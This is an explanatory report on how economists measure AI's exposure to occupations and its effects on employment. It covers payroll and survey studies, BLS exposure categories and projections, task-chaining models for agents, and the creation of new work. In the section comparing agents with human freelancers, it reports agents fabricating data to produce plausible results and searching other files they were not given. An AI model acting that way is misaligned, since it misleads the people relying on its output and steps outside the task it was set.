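| Period | Execution share | 2023 exposure score |
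|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 1.05% | 0.45% |
| 2016–2019 | 1.25% | 0.72% |
| 2019–2022 | 1.00% | 0.54% |
| 2022–2025 | 1.16% | 0.89% |

Execution-heavy occupations grew more slowly in every period, with no sign of a break after 2022. The test could detect only a large break, so it does not rule out a modest AI effect. Occupations with high exposure scores also grew more slowly long before language models existed. That relationship was steeper after 2022 than during the pandemic years, but not significantly steeper than in 2016–2019.

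Exposed white-collar jobs grew more slowly in 2022–2025, but earlier periods suggest that much of the slowdown continues an older trend. Looking only at 2022–2025 could therefore overstate AI's effect. The slowdown is also mostly a difference between broad families of occupations, such as office support and health care. When Gan compared occupations within the same family over 2019–2025, the effect of execution shrank from −0.70 to −0.14 and was no longer significant.

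Gan also compared the same occupation across industries, which controls for anything particular to the occupation. Between 2022 and 2025, execution-heavy occupations shrank faster in sectors where more firms had used AI in 2017. But the estimate for 2016–2019 was about as large, though not statistically significant, and the result changed sign once Gan accounted for the use of specialized software. His most suggestive finding for AI is that occupations high in both execution and recorded Claude use did 11.5% worse between 2022 and 2025 than occupations low in both, and 5.6% worse after adjusting for occupational family and other differences.

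Gan found no employment effect for young workers when he compared people aged 22–30 with those aged 35–64 in the CPS. He looked at whether members of the labor force had a job, which, as he points out, misses people who never entered an occupation or stopped looking for work. His result therefore does not contradict the ADP finding about hiring.

### Denmark, France and Canada

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used a survey rather than exposure scores to identify which workers in Denmark were affected by chatbots. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, asked whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and the results ruled out average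 effects larger than 1%.

The survey is strong evidence that workers who adopted early chatbots did not lose pay or hours as a result. It is weaker evidence about beginners, since it leaves out people who never got a job in one of the occupations it covers. It also ends in 2024, before employers had much experience with agents.

The French Treasury reports an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, which is closer to the American findings. It says the first layoffs attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, but some employers blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons. It thinks studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption of AI is still modest.

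In a Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) separated jobs that AI might replace from jobs it might complement. Employment generally grew in both groups between November 2022 and December 2025. Some of the trends predated AI, and Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether the more recent ones came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States.

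Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* (2026) notes that, in the same study, employment of Canadians aged 15–29 rose while hiring of young people fell in both exposed and unexposed jobs. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports a similar conclusion from a later Statistics Canada study. If hiring also fell in jobs that AI can hardly affect, something other than AI must explain at least part of the decline.

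The Bank of Canada is more concerned, having found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are increasingly struggling to find work. It looked at people searching for jobs instead of total employment, using exposure scores for US occupations that it matched to Canadian ones with a crosswalk. The finding could be true even if employment in those occupations is growing, because people who lose a job in one may still take longer to find another.

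### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the sources count different people. Payroll records can directly show a drop in hiring, while unemployment figures, Gan's age test and a survey of current workers all leave out people who never got a first job. The findings of no effect from those three sources are therefore compatible with a decline in entry-level hiring. But they conflict with any claim that AI has already pushed large numbers of experienced workers out of exposed occupations.

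Differences between datasets may also help explain a dispute over whether remote work accounts for the apparent effect of AI exposure on junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that the effect shrank sharply and often disappeared once they controlled for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on ADP records, the effect remained. They defined junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a seniority rating for each role, so the results may differ because of the definition as well as the data.

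The period a study covers also matters, though less. The ACS comparison and the Danish survey both end in 2024, and the ADP gap has widened since then. Gan's longer series is most useful for showing how exposed jobs were doing before the pandemic, which studies that start in 2021 or 2022 can't do.

The employment gap among young workers in the ADP data seems to change little with the choice of exposure score, even though scores from different rating models can change other employment estimates a great deal. A likely reason is that nearly all the scores rank office work above manual work, and the gap is large enough to appear under any such ranking. This consistency makes the gap more credible but also weaker evidence about AI, because a list of occupations that employ many graduates would probably show much of the same gap.

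Eloundou and colleagues published their scores in March 2023, before most of the divergence. A forecaster who used them to predict which jobs would become harder for beginners to enter would have been broadly right, at least about American office work. Blinder's scores and those of Frey and Osborne did less well. But a forecaster using the Eloundou scores would have been wrong about workers in their forties, and the scores do not distinguish between age groups. Most of the evidence supports a real decline in entry-level hiring in these jobs, but how much of it AI caused remains uncertain.

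### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' exposure categories

On August 27, 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the country's official job projections, added an exposure category for every occupation it projects. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes the method, which combines five existing scores.

Three of the five scores are theoretical. Felten, Raj and Seamans created the first, an ability-based index. Eloundou and colleagues published the second in 2023 in six versions, with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\zeta$ each calculated once from human ratings and once from GPT-4's. Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang produced the third by having the older GPT-3.5 Turbo apply Eloundou and colleagues' rubric. The other two scores, one from Anthropic and one from Microsoft, are based on records of AI use.

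BLS turned them into categories in several steps:

1. It matched each score to its own list of 831 occupations, using crosswalks where the codes differed.
2. It converted every score into a percentile rank, which is the share of occupations with a strictly lower score. A rank of 0.8 means that 80% of the occupations scored lower. For Eloundou and colleagues, it ranked all six versions and took the median.
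3. It filled the gaps. Five scores for 831 occupations make 4,155 values, of which 211 were missing, affecting 75 occupations. BLS predicted each missing rank from the other scores and from the broad group that the occupation belongs to.
4. It took the median of the three theoretical ranks, and separately the median of the two ranks based on use.
5. It ran a clustering algorithm, which groups occupations whose pairs of medians are close together, and labelled the four resulting groups low, moderate, high and very high.

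Suppose an occupation has theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and ranks of 0.7 and 0.3 for use. Its theoretical median is 0.8. The median of two values is their average, so its median for use is 0.5. The algorithm then groups it with occupations near the point (0.8, 0.5).

Ranks make sense because the order of occupations is much more stable than the levels of the scores, and medians limit the effect of one odd rating. But the five scores are not fully independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the 2023 rubric, and Anthropic's measure counts only tasks that the 2023 scores rate as exposed, so three of the five scores depend on that rubric. The theoretical group has three scores, and two of them depend on the rubric. When those two agree, the median will be close to their shared value whatever the third score is.

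Ranks also don't reflect how far AI has advanced, since they would all stay the same if AI became twice as useful in every occupation. BLS says a "high" category means only high compared with other occupations. It also notes that the theoretical scores describe AI as of mid-2023 or earlier, and that all five sources treat an occupation as a set of independent parts, which leaves out bottlenecks and dependencies between tasks.

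### "Not a forecast"

BLS states that a category is "not a forecast of employment growth or decline", so a job's category, high or low, doesn't show whether employment will fall. The categories also don't predict wages, productivity, the chance that employers will adopt AI or the number of workers it might replace, and they don't separate automation from augmentation.

The BLS disclaimer that its exposure categories do not predict employment or pay is more careful than the presentation of most earlier indices, and the employment record supports it. But BLS also offers the categories to help people make "informed career planning decisions", and a person choosing a career mostly wants to know whether there will be jobs and what they will pay. The best evidence since 2022 suggests that a "very high" rating may be a fair warning to someone about to apply for a first office job in the US, but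 that it gives a 45-year-old in the same occupation little reason to leave.

### How BLS projects employment instead

BLS uses exposure estimates to decide which occupations to research first, but it doesn't calculate its job projections from the exposure categories. The 2025–35 projections cover about 800 occupations in about 300 industries and start from historical trends. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that they assume productivity and technology will progress at about the pace of the past. Staff then research what the historical data might miss, and adjust the projections only where they find convincing evidence. For AI, including agents, most of the adjustments are in computing, the arts and media, business and finance, sales, office support and legal services.

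Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, give examples of how BLS staff decide whether to adjust a projection for a new technology. In the early 2000s, staff saw digital cameras replacing film and lowered the projection for photographic process workers, although employment had not yet started to fall. In the 2010s, they judged self-driving vehicles too uncertain to include and made no adjustment for truck drivers. Employment of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

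BLS projections can get the direction of employment changes right and still be far off on the size. BLS projected a 23.6% decline in photographic process workers between 2004 and 2014, but their employment fell about 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800.

For AI, the staff ask how demand will respond as well as which tasks AI can do, so occupations with similar exposure can get very different projections. These are the projections for 2023–33, which rely on information available in June 2024:

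| Occupation | Projected change in employment, 2023–33 |
|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9% |
| Personal financial advisors | +17.1% |
| Lawyers | +5.2% |
| All occupations | +4.0% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −4.4% |
| Auto damage insurance appraisers | −9.2% |

Machovec and colleagues accept that AI suits much of what software developers do, but they expect cheaper software to increase demand for it and AI systems to need developers too. For financial advisors, they reason that older people have more savings and more complicated finances, and seldom use automated advice. AI can estimate damage from drone photographs for claims adjusters, and they don't expect enough new demand to make up for the work this saves.

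This approach covers the steps between exposure and employment that an index leaves out, but it relies on judgments about demand that could be wrong. If customers buy only a little more software when it gets cheaper, developers' employment could fall. The staff acknowledge this possibility and say there was no clear evidence for it at the time. Judging each occupation separately also takes a lot of work.

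BLS projections agree only slightly with the exposure scores. Massenkoff and McCrory found that projected growth for 2024–34 was 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure. At that rate, employment of computer programmers, who have a score of 75%, would grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than employment in an occupation with a score of zero. The 2023 scores alone had no relationship with the projections. Massenkoff and McCrory also note that the government's past occupational forecasts got the direction right but added little to extending past growth in a straight line.

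Machovec and colleagues write that BLS methods "are not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change". This was reasonable until recently, because employers tend to adopt a technology more slowly than its makers expect. BLS now says recent developments in AI raise the prospect of faster progress than in the past. Partly for that reason, it publishes new projections every year, and the 2026–36 set is due in 2027. If employers adopt agents much faster than they adopted earlier technologies, the projections will probably miss part of the change until it shows up in employment data.

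## Agents that carry out chains of tasks

An exposure index scores each task on its own, as if a worker would hand it to an AI system, check the result and go on to the next. People use chatbots roughly like that, but an agent can work through several tasks before anyone checks the results, so the time it saves depends partly on which tasks follow one another.

### Steps, chains and checks

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, describe production as a fixed sequence of necessary steps. For each step, a firm can have a worker do it by hand, have a worker give it to an AI system and check the result, or let the AI system do it and continue to the next step without a check. They call a run of steps done in this third way a chain, and a person checks only the chain's final output.

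One example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents the findings. The data scientist could ask AI only for the draft. If they asked for the whole report instead, AI would also find and analyze the data, and the data scientist would still have only one output to check.

The drawback is that every step in the chain has to succeed. Suppose one attempt takes the worker $t$ minutes to request and check, and AI gets step $i$ right with probability $q_i$. If the worker repeats the chain until it works, the expected time is

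$$\frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n}$$

Two hypothetical jobs illustrate how this affects an exposure score. Each has six ten-minute steps, so it takes an hour by hand. AI can do four of the steps in each job, and for now the example assumes that it never makes a mistake. Requesting and checking a piece of AI work takes five minutes, however many steps it covers. AI can do steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the clustered job, and steps 1, 3, 4 and 6 in the scattered job.

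An index gives both jobs a score of 4/6, or 0.67, because AI halves the time for four of the six steps in each, which is enough to pass the test in the 2023 rubric. But the clustered job needs one check and the scattered job needs three.

| | Time on AI checks | Time on manual steps | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either job, checking every AI step separately | 20 min | 20 min | 40 min | 33% |
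| Scattered job, using chains | 15 min | 20 min | 35 min | 42% |
| Clustered job, using chains | 5 min | 20 min | 25 min | 58% |

Adding up separate task scores gives the first row for both jobs, which understates the saving by 5 minutes in the scattered job and by 15 minutes in the clustered one.

The gap in time saved between the two jobs depends on how reliable the AI is. If it gets each step right only 60% of the time, a chain of four succeeds about once in eight attempts, so the clustered job does better with two chains of two. That saves about 12 minutes, compared with 9 for the scattered job. The order of the steps therefore matters more as agents improve.

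The time saved also depends on how long each check takes, and longer work usually takes longer to check. For simplicity, Demirer and colleagues assume that checking takes the same effort for a chain of any length, but they note that a longer chain can still be worthwhile if the extra checking takes less effort than doing the extra step. If each additional step in a chain adds two minutes to the check, the clustered job saves 29 minutes and the scattered job saves 23.

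A chain can save time even when it includes steps that AI does badly. In one of the paper's examples, three steps take 25, 6 and 8 minutes by hand (the minutes are only for illustration). AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and an attempt takes the worker 25, 3.5 and 4 minutes, respectively, to request and check. If the steps are handled separately, only the last is faster with AI, and the job takes 35.4 minutes. As a chain, the job takes 15.6 minutes because the worker doesn't have to check the first two steps. None of the steps would pass the 2023 test of halving the time, so an index based on that test would give the job a score of zero. The chain saves this much time only if the worker is willing to reject about three attempts in four and failures are easy to spot in the final output.

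Savings may also arrive in jumps. In a two-step example from Demirer and colleagues, AI quality ranges from 0 to 1. The firm uses no AI below 0.5, then uses it only for the easier step until quality reaches about 0.92, when it switches to an AI chain of both steps. After each switch, further improvements in quality save the firm more. A forecast that assumes the effects of AI grow steadily with its abilities would overestimate the early effects and underestimate the later ones.

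### Regrouping what is left into jobs

Over a longer period, a firm can also change which steps belong to which job. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's pay rises with all the skills a job requires, and that the firm pays that rate for every minute, including the easy ones. The cost of a job is then

$$\text{total skill} \times (\text{time on its tasks} + \text{time spent handing work on})$$

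Firms can save on pay by dividing work into narrow jobs, but this adds hand-offs between workers, so they end up with jobs of intermediate breadth. For example, a university pays a professor's rate for wiping the board, because finding someone cheaper in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved.

AI changes both sides of this trade-off. When it takes over skilled steps, the remaining ones need less training, so combining them into a single job becomes cheaper. But AI can also summarize work for the next person, which makes splitting jobs up cheaper. Demirer and colleagues conclude that their theory doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower, but it does identify what researchers would have to measure to find out.

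Exposure indices are limited because they score today's jobs. Suppose an agent can carry out a chain of tasks now divided among a paralegal, a bookkeeper and an office clerk. Someone will have to check the result, and the three occupations' scores don't indicate who that will be.

### Do people use AI in runs of neighboring tasks?

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues needed to know the order in which people do their tasks, which O\*NET doesn't record. They asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in a sensible order. They also used a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement, in which practitioners had listed 13,482 steps in the order they do them. They used the human ratings from 2023 to identify the steps that AI could do, and Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to identify the ones that people use it for.

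The tasks that people use AI for come in runs. The average run was 1.45 tasks in the O\*NET data and 1.16 steps in the business processes, both longer than in randomly shuffled data. Among similar tasks in different occupations, people were about 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the one next to it. The gap was 4 to 6 points after controls for the occupational group or the type of activity. With those controls, tasks two places away made no detectable difference.

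The most relevant test for exposure indices compares workflows with the same share of exposed steps. If the theory is right, people should use AI less where those steps are scattered. This was clearly true of the business processes, where an increase of one standard deviation in scattering was associated with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. In the O\*NET data, the estimates were close to zero. Demirer and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the O\*NET order being only a language model's guess. But the business process data also have a weakness, since each step is labeled using the most similar O\*NET task and many steps have no good match. Only 4% of the steps count as done with AI, compared with 13% of O\*NET tasks.

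None of these tests measures a chain directly. Anthropic's classifier assigns each conversation to one task, so neighboring tasks in the data may come from different people who each asked for one thing and checked it. Most Claude use was still conversational when Anthropic collected the records. The results fit the theory, but people may use AI for neighboring tasks simply because those tasks are similar.

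### How evenly exposure is spread

An average score also hides whether AI affects a few of an occupation's tasks a lot or all of them a little. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, studied this difference over more than a century of US census data. No official task descriptions go back far enough, so they had a language model with web search list each occupation's tasks for every decade from 1850 to 2010. They counted a task as exposed to a patent if the two texts were unusually similar, and measured its exposure as the share of the period's patents that met this standard.

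They then calculated two numbers for each occupation. One is the mean exposure $m$ of its $n$ tasks. The other measures how concentrated the exposure is:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (e_j - m)^2$$

where $e_j$ is the exposure of task $j$. Employment grew more slowly in occupations with a higher mean. Among occupations with the same mean, it grew faster where exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could spend the freed time on the others. Schmidt and colleagues contrast the automatic telephone exchange, which took over the whole job of an operator, with a tool that fills in expense reports for academic economists. The benefit of concentration was especially large for the youngest people already working in an occupation.

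The pattern held in most periods, though not in 1880–1920, when the census changed how it defined occupations. To reduce the chance that labor shortages had caused the inventions, Schmidt and colleagues also predicted patents in each field from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. The main weaknesses are that a language model wrote the task lists and that the method only compares occupations with each other, so it can't show whether total employment would rise or fall.

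Anyone with task-level scores can calculate the concentration as well as the mean, and doing so would improve most indices with little extra work. But the concentration doesn't reflect the order of the steps, so the clustered and scattered jobs in the example above have the same concentration, 0.22, as well as the same mean, 0.67. A third job in which every step scored 0.67 would have the same mean but a concentration of zero, and judging by history, employment in it would probably do worst. Agents may also make exposure less concentrated. A tool that drafts letters affects a few of an office worker's tasks, but an agent that can use all of the worker's software may affect nearly all of them.

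### Agents and people on the same tasks

The argument so far assumes that an agent follows the same steps as a person. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* by recording people and agents doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. They hired 48 freelancers, three per task, and used four agent setups. Software then converted the recorded clicks, keystrokes and commands into comparable lists of steps.

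Agents and people shared some steps but carried them out differently. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including design, while people mostly worked by eye in ordinary applications. A program can clean a table, analyze it and draw the chart in one run, so three steps in a description of human work may be one step for an agent. Scoring the three steps separately would then count two hand-offs that no longer exist.

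The agents finished 88–97% faster than the average person and cost 90–96% less, but their work was worse. They sometimes made up data to produce a plausible result, or searched for other files when they couldn't read the ones they had. They ran on models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the gap in quality has probably narrowed since.

The freelancers could also use AI, which provides some evidence about how long checking takes. Those who fitted AI into their usual way of working were 24.3% faster, while those who handed over whole parts of the work were 17.7% slower, mostly because of the time they spent checking and fixing the results. In the clustered job, a slowdown of that size would mean spending about 47 minutes to request, check and repair work that takes 40 minutes by hand. The freelancers chose how to use AI, so the slower ones may also have had harder tasks.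 Still, the result shows why forecasts need to account for checking time, which no exposure index measures.

### Rating tasks for delegation

Several researchers have built new measures specifically for agents. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, replaced the question of whether AI could halve the time with whether a worker could hand the task over. In October 2026, they had two Claude models rate all 18,796 O\*NET tasks on four levels:

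| Level | What it means | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful role | An agent can't do or noticeably speed up the task | 25.9% |
| Augmentation | A person does the task, with AI helping at each step | 24.1% |
| Partial delegation | An agent does large parts, but a person does an essential step or corrects the result | 47.6% |
| Full delegation | A person only assigns the task and accepts the result | 2.4% |

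Unlike the 2023 rubric, this scale separates helping workers from replacing them. The index also records barriers to full delegation: a need for physical presence, legal accountability, personal trust, or access to systems and data. In office work, lack of access was the most common barrier, affecting 64–74% of the weighted tasks. Knowing the type of barrier is useful for forecasting because an employer can often solve an access problem by connecting the agent to the company's systems, while removing a requirement for a licensed professional's signature may take a change in the law.

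However, the index adds very little as a ranking of occupations. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño wrote in advance that a correlation above 0.80 with the 2023 scores would show this, and the correlation was 0.93. The levels of the scores also change substantially with the rating model and its instructions. Weighted by global employment, the share of working time rated at partial or full delegation was 35% with one model and 51% with the other. When the researchers used a standard set of instructions that describes the model as a coding agent with tools, the share of tasks in a test sample that the stricter model rated as delegable rose from 38% to 57%.

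The 2.4% figure for full delegation looks especially uncertain. A group led by one of the researchers rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers and considered 50 of them fully delegable. The models' combined rating put 42 of those 50 one level lower. The disagreement was mostly about whether a person still has to check the result, which determines how much an agent saves. Each rating covers a single task, so the index can't show that an agent could do five partly delegable tasks in a row with one check.

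Replacing O\*NET with a European list of skills, rated by one of the models using the same rubric, weakened the link between a country's income and its delegable work by about a third. The choice of list therefore affects the results.

### Counting tools and published skills

Developers publish many of the tools that AI agents use, such as functions for reading a database or sending an email, through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and used a language model to match each to an O\*NET task.

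Of the 18,796 tasks, 2,060 (about 11%) had at least one matching tool. (The paper's next sentence gives 1,874, which would be 10%.) Only 766 tasks, about 4%, had ten or more tools. Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads of the packages containing them.

The 11% is best read as the share of tasks for which someone has published a specialized tool. It doesn't measure how many tasks agents can do, because a tool that controls a web browser can help with thousands of tasks but the method assigns it to one. Such general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the period, so the count is becoming less informative. Stein also considers the matches to individual tasks less reliable than those to 12 broad categories, and human checkers agreed only modestly even on the categories. The count is direct evidence of where developers are working,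 which ratings can't provide, but it doesn't show how often people use agents for those tasks.

Stein suggested tracking skills instead. A skill is a file of instructions that teaches an agent a procedure, so it indicates the purpose of the work better than a browser tool does. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, collected 3.8 million of these files from the code-sharing site GitHub and kept about 888,000 after removing duplicates, files in other languages and files unrelated to work. They turned each file's short description and each O\*NET task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the descriptions were to the tasks. A task's score is its average similarity to all 888,000 skills, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by importance.

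Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the 2023 scores that give full credit for added software, but only 0.26 with Anthropic's observed exposure. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that people build agents where the technology is capable, while chatbot use spreads more casually. They also found that scores rise with pay in most occupations but fall with pay in those that require a master's degree or more. Work in those occupations may be too hard to write down as instructions, or professionals may prefer not to write it down.

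Publishing instructions for an agent is stronger evidence of intent to delegate than sending a single chat message. Averaging across skills weakens that evidence, because a task that one excellent skill covers completely would still score low if the other 887,999 skills were unrelated to it. Industrial production managers scored slightly higher than web developers, which probably reflects shared vocabulary more than the use of agents to manage factories. The files also come from people who publish code on GitHub, who are not typical workers.

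Lee and colleagues split occupations into high and low groups on their own scores and on Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores. Of the occupations rated high on either measure, a third were rated high on both, the same overlap you would expect between two unrelated halves of a list. This suggests that the 2013 scores give almost no information about where people are building agents, rather than the sharp difference from the older predictions that Lee and colleagues describe.

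Many skill files set out a whole procedure in order, so they contain much of the information needed to apply the chaining theory. The index discards this sequence because it uses only the short description and compares it with one task at a time. It also cannot identify a skill for work that no occupation does, since every description has some similarity to every task. Lee and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their index covers only the displacement of existing tasks, and they suggest that finding new work will require task lists built from sources such as job postings and agents' operating records.

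## New kinds of human work, and who will do them

An exposure index is based on the work people do now, much of which is recent. Over the past century, jobs in farming, textiles and mining declined while medicine, software, finance and personal care added new kinds of jobs. Economists call these additions new work. New work produces the reinstatement effect, which can offset some or all of the work that machines take over. Whether it will do so again depends partly on whether people or AI agents do the new tasks.

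### Dating jobs from census records

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured new work in the United States from 1940 to 2018 with a method that the economist Lin introduced in 2011. Census respondents describe their jobs in their own words, and Census Bureau staff convert these descriptions into occupation codes using an index of about 30,000 job titles. Each decade, staff add titles that keep turning up in the responses. Autor and colleagues compared each edition of the index with the one before to find when each title first appeared. "Technician, fingernail" appeared in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018.

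The date shows when the Bureau recognized a job, which can be long after someone first did it. In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as bicycle merchant. Ten years later they wrote "Inventor, aeroplane", but airplane designers didn't get an entry in the index until 1950. Many new titles are also specialties within old trades, such as solar electrician, which is an electrician's job that requires some new skills.

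Autor and colleagues estimate that most current employment is in job specialties introduced after 1940. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson put the share at about 60% in 2018.

Estimates like this have usually relied on counting job titles. If an occupation has 200 titles and 10 of them are new, researchers count 5% of its workers as doing new work. This assumes that a title has its full share of workers as soon as it enters the index, but a new title may take years to attract them, or may fade away.

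Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, avoided the problem by using confidential survey records that contain what each worker wrote. They matched every description to the closest title in the index. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper, published under the same title, 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970.

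The 60% and 18% estimates are compatible because they start 30 years apart and use different methods. The 18% is probably the better guide to how fast new work builds up. Spread evenly since 1970, it comes to just under 0.4 percentage points of employment a year. At that pace, a forecast that ignored new work would miss about 2% of jobs after five years and about 9% by 2050. AI could speed this up, but the census record can't show that yet. The paper uses the 2018 edition of the index, which came out four years before ChatGPT.

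### Which inventions create jobs

Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. Since 1980, it has been mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. SciTechDaily reports that about 74% of professional jobs are of a kind created since 1940.

To explain where new titles appear, Autor and colleagues compared the text of every US utility patent issued from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. The first was its list of job titles, which they used to represent what its workers produce. The second was its entry in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, O\*NET's predecessor, which describes the tasks they do. They counted a patent as augmenting an occupation if its text was close to the titles, and as automating it if its text was close to the tasks. A patent could count as both or neither.

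A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails counted as augmentation for the occupation that includes nail technicians, because it gave them a new service to sell. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat counted as automation for laundry and dry-cleaning workers.

New job titles appeared mostly in occupations with many augmenting patents. Automating patents didn't predict new titles, although occupations with many patents of one kind tended to have many of the other. Employment grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. To check that growing occupations weren't just attracting inventors, the researchers predicted the flow of patents from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the results held up.

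Demand also affected how quickly new job titles appeared. Competition from Chinese imports made them appear more slowly in the occupations it hit, while changes in the age of the population made them appear more quickly in others, particularly in personal services.

These results show a gap in exposure indices that better scoring can't close. An index compares AI with an occupation's listed tasks, much as the automation measure compares patents with them. If the historical pattern holds, such a comparison can help identify the occupations that will lose work to machines, but not those that will gain new kinds of work. An index for 1999 could have scored every task of a nail technician correctly and still have missed the new service.

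New work has not fully offset automation in recent decades. Workers' share of US national income has fallen by about 6 percentage points, or 10%, since the early 2000s. Autor and colleagues also found that automation has reduced labor demand more since 1980 than before, while the boost from augmentation has not grown. They warn that their patent measures are too rough to settle this.

### Who holds the new jobs

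The 2026 paper found that the people who do new kinds of work differ from those who take on more of the existing work. Workers under 30 are the most likely to hold new kinds of jobs, and those aged 55–64 are the least likely. From 2011 to 2023, people with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold such jobs than high school graduates were. For workers without a college degree, recent new work has mostly been in health and personal services, where it tends to pay less than the factory and clerical jobs that were new in 1950.

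New jobs also pay more than existing jobs for similar workers. Autor and colleagues attribute this premium to expertise, meaning skill that a job needs and few people have. Hardly anyone knows how to do a new kind of job at first, and the premium shrinks as more people learn, so it is largest for the newest jobs. The premium is four times as large for jobs tied to new technology, such as database administrator, as for other new jobs, such as conference planner.

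New jobs tend to go to the young and educated, so they rarely help people who have lost their work. Autor and Thompson point out that displaced factory workers seldom became computer programmers, and that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising during Britain's Industrial Revolution.

The age pattern gives some reason to doubt that new work will soon make up for AI's effects. Young workers have usually been the first to move into new kinds of jobs, but their employment in exposed American occupations has fallen behind since 2022. Some may have found jobs that are too new to have a title. The payroll records that show the decline wouldn't reveal this, because they sort workers into existing occupations.

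### How new tasks reach O\*NET

Most exposure indices use O\*NET's task list, which changes even more slowly than the census index in some respects. Lewis, Gregory and Morris (2025), in *Adding Drone-Specific Tasks to the O\*NET Database*, describe how a task that someone writes in on O\*NET's questionnaire reaches the main list:

1. Once a year, analysts review the write-ins. If several people in an occupation have suggested much the same thing, the analysts may draft a new statement.
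2. O\*NET publishes the statement in a separate file of "emerging tasks", where it waits for the next survey of that occupation.
3. The new respondents rate the statement, which has to meet O\*NET's 25% relevance threshold to stay.

A task therefore needs two rounds of surveys to reach the main list. At O\*NET's past pace, the rounds would be around nine years apart. The pace may be improving. The August 2026 release had new data from workers and experts for 208 occupations, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026). At that rate, the gap would be between four and five years, which is still long compared with the history of AI agents. The 25% rule also excludes a task that, for example, one worker in six does, even if it fills most of that worker's day.

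O\*NET's *Emerging Tasks* file had 236 statements in May 2023, 328 earlier in 2026, and 338 after the August release, which is less than 2% of the number in the main list. The August release added or updated emerging tasks for 49 occupations, but the file grew by only ten statements, presumably because O\*NET removed others from it once surveys had settled whether to keep them.

Most of these tasks are not new work either. O\*NET's examples include laboratory staff doing blood typing and dental technicians meeting patients to discuss appliances. Singulariki's *Where work is changing*, an unofficial site that republishes the file, counts 275 new tasks and 53 revisions. Shampooers top its ranking of the fastest-changing jobs, with five new tasks that include laundering towels. None of the sample tasks it shows for the highest-ranked occupations involves generative AI. The file seems mainly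 to correct omissions, so its size is a poor measure of how fast work is changing.

O\*NET added drone work to its database after a deliberate search for new tasks. The database already contained job titles such as "Commercial Drone Technician", but no task that described using a drone. Lewis and colleagues asked GPT-4 to suggest emerging tasks for all 923 occupations, which cost less than $40 and produced 9,366 suggestions. They picked out 103 related to drones, and two analysts removed 41 as redundant, implausible or otherwise unsuitable. Twelve drone specialists then reviewed the remaining 62. In May 2025, O\*NET published drone tasks for 55 occupations, from surveyors to forest technicians.

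This is much quicker than waiting for write-ins, and O\*NET could repeat it for AI agents. But the specialists judged four of the tasks likely to become relevant only within the next five years, and O\*NET published none of them. It dropped one as unimportant and set three aside to reconsider later. That is sensible for a database meant to describe current work, but those four tasks were the most interesting in the project for a forecaster.

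An exposure index is calculated from an occupation's existing tasks, so it leaves out any that workers take on later. Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, and AI can do four of them completely, giving it a score of 0.4. Over the next decade, its workers might take on four new tasks of the same weight that only people can do, or none. If demand for the old tasks stays the same, the occupation could keep all its workers in the first case and lose 40% of them in the second. Its starting score would be 0.4 in both cases, however accurate the ratings were.

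### Tasks that AI is adding to human jobs

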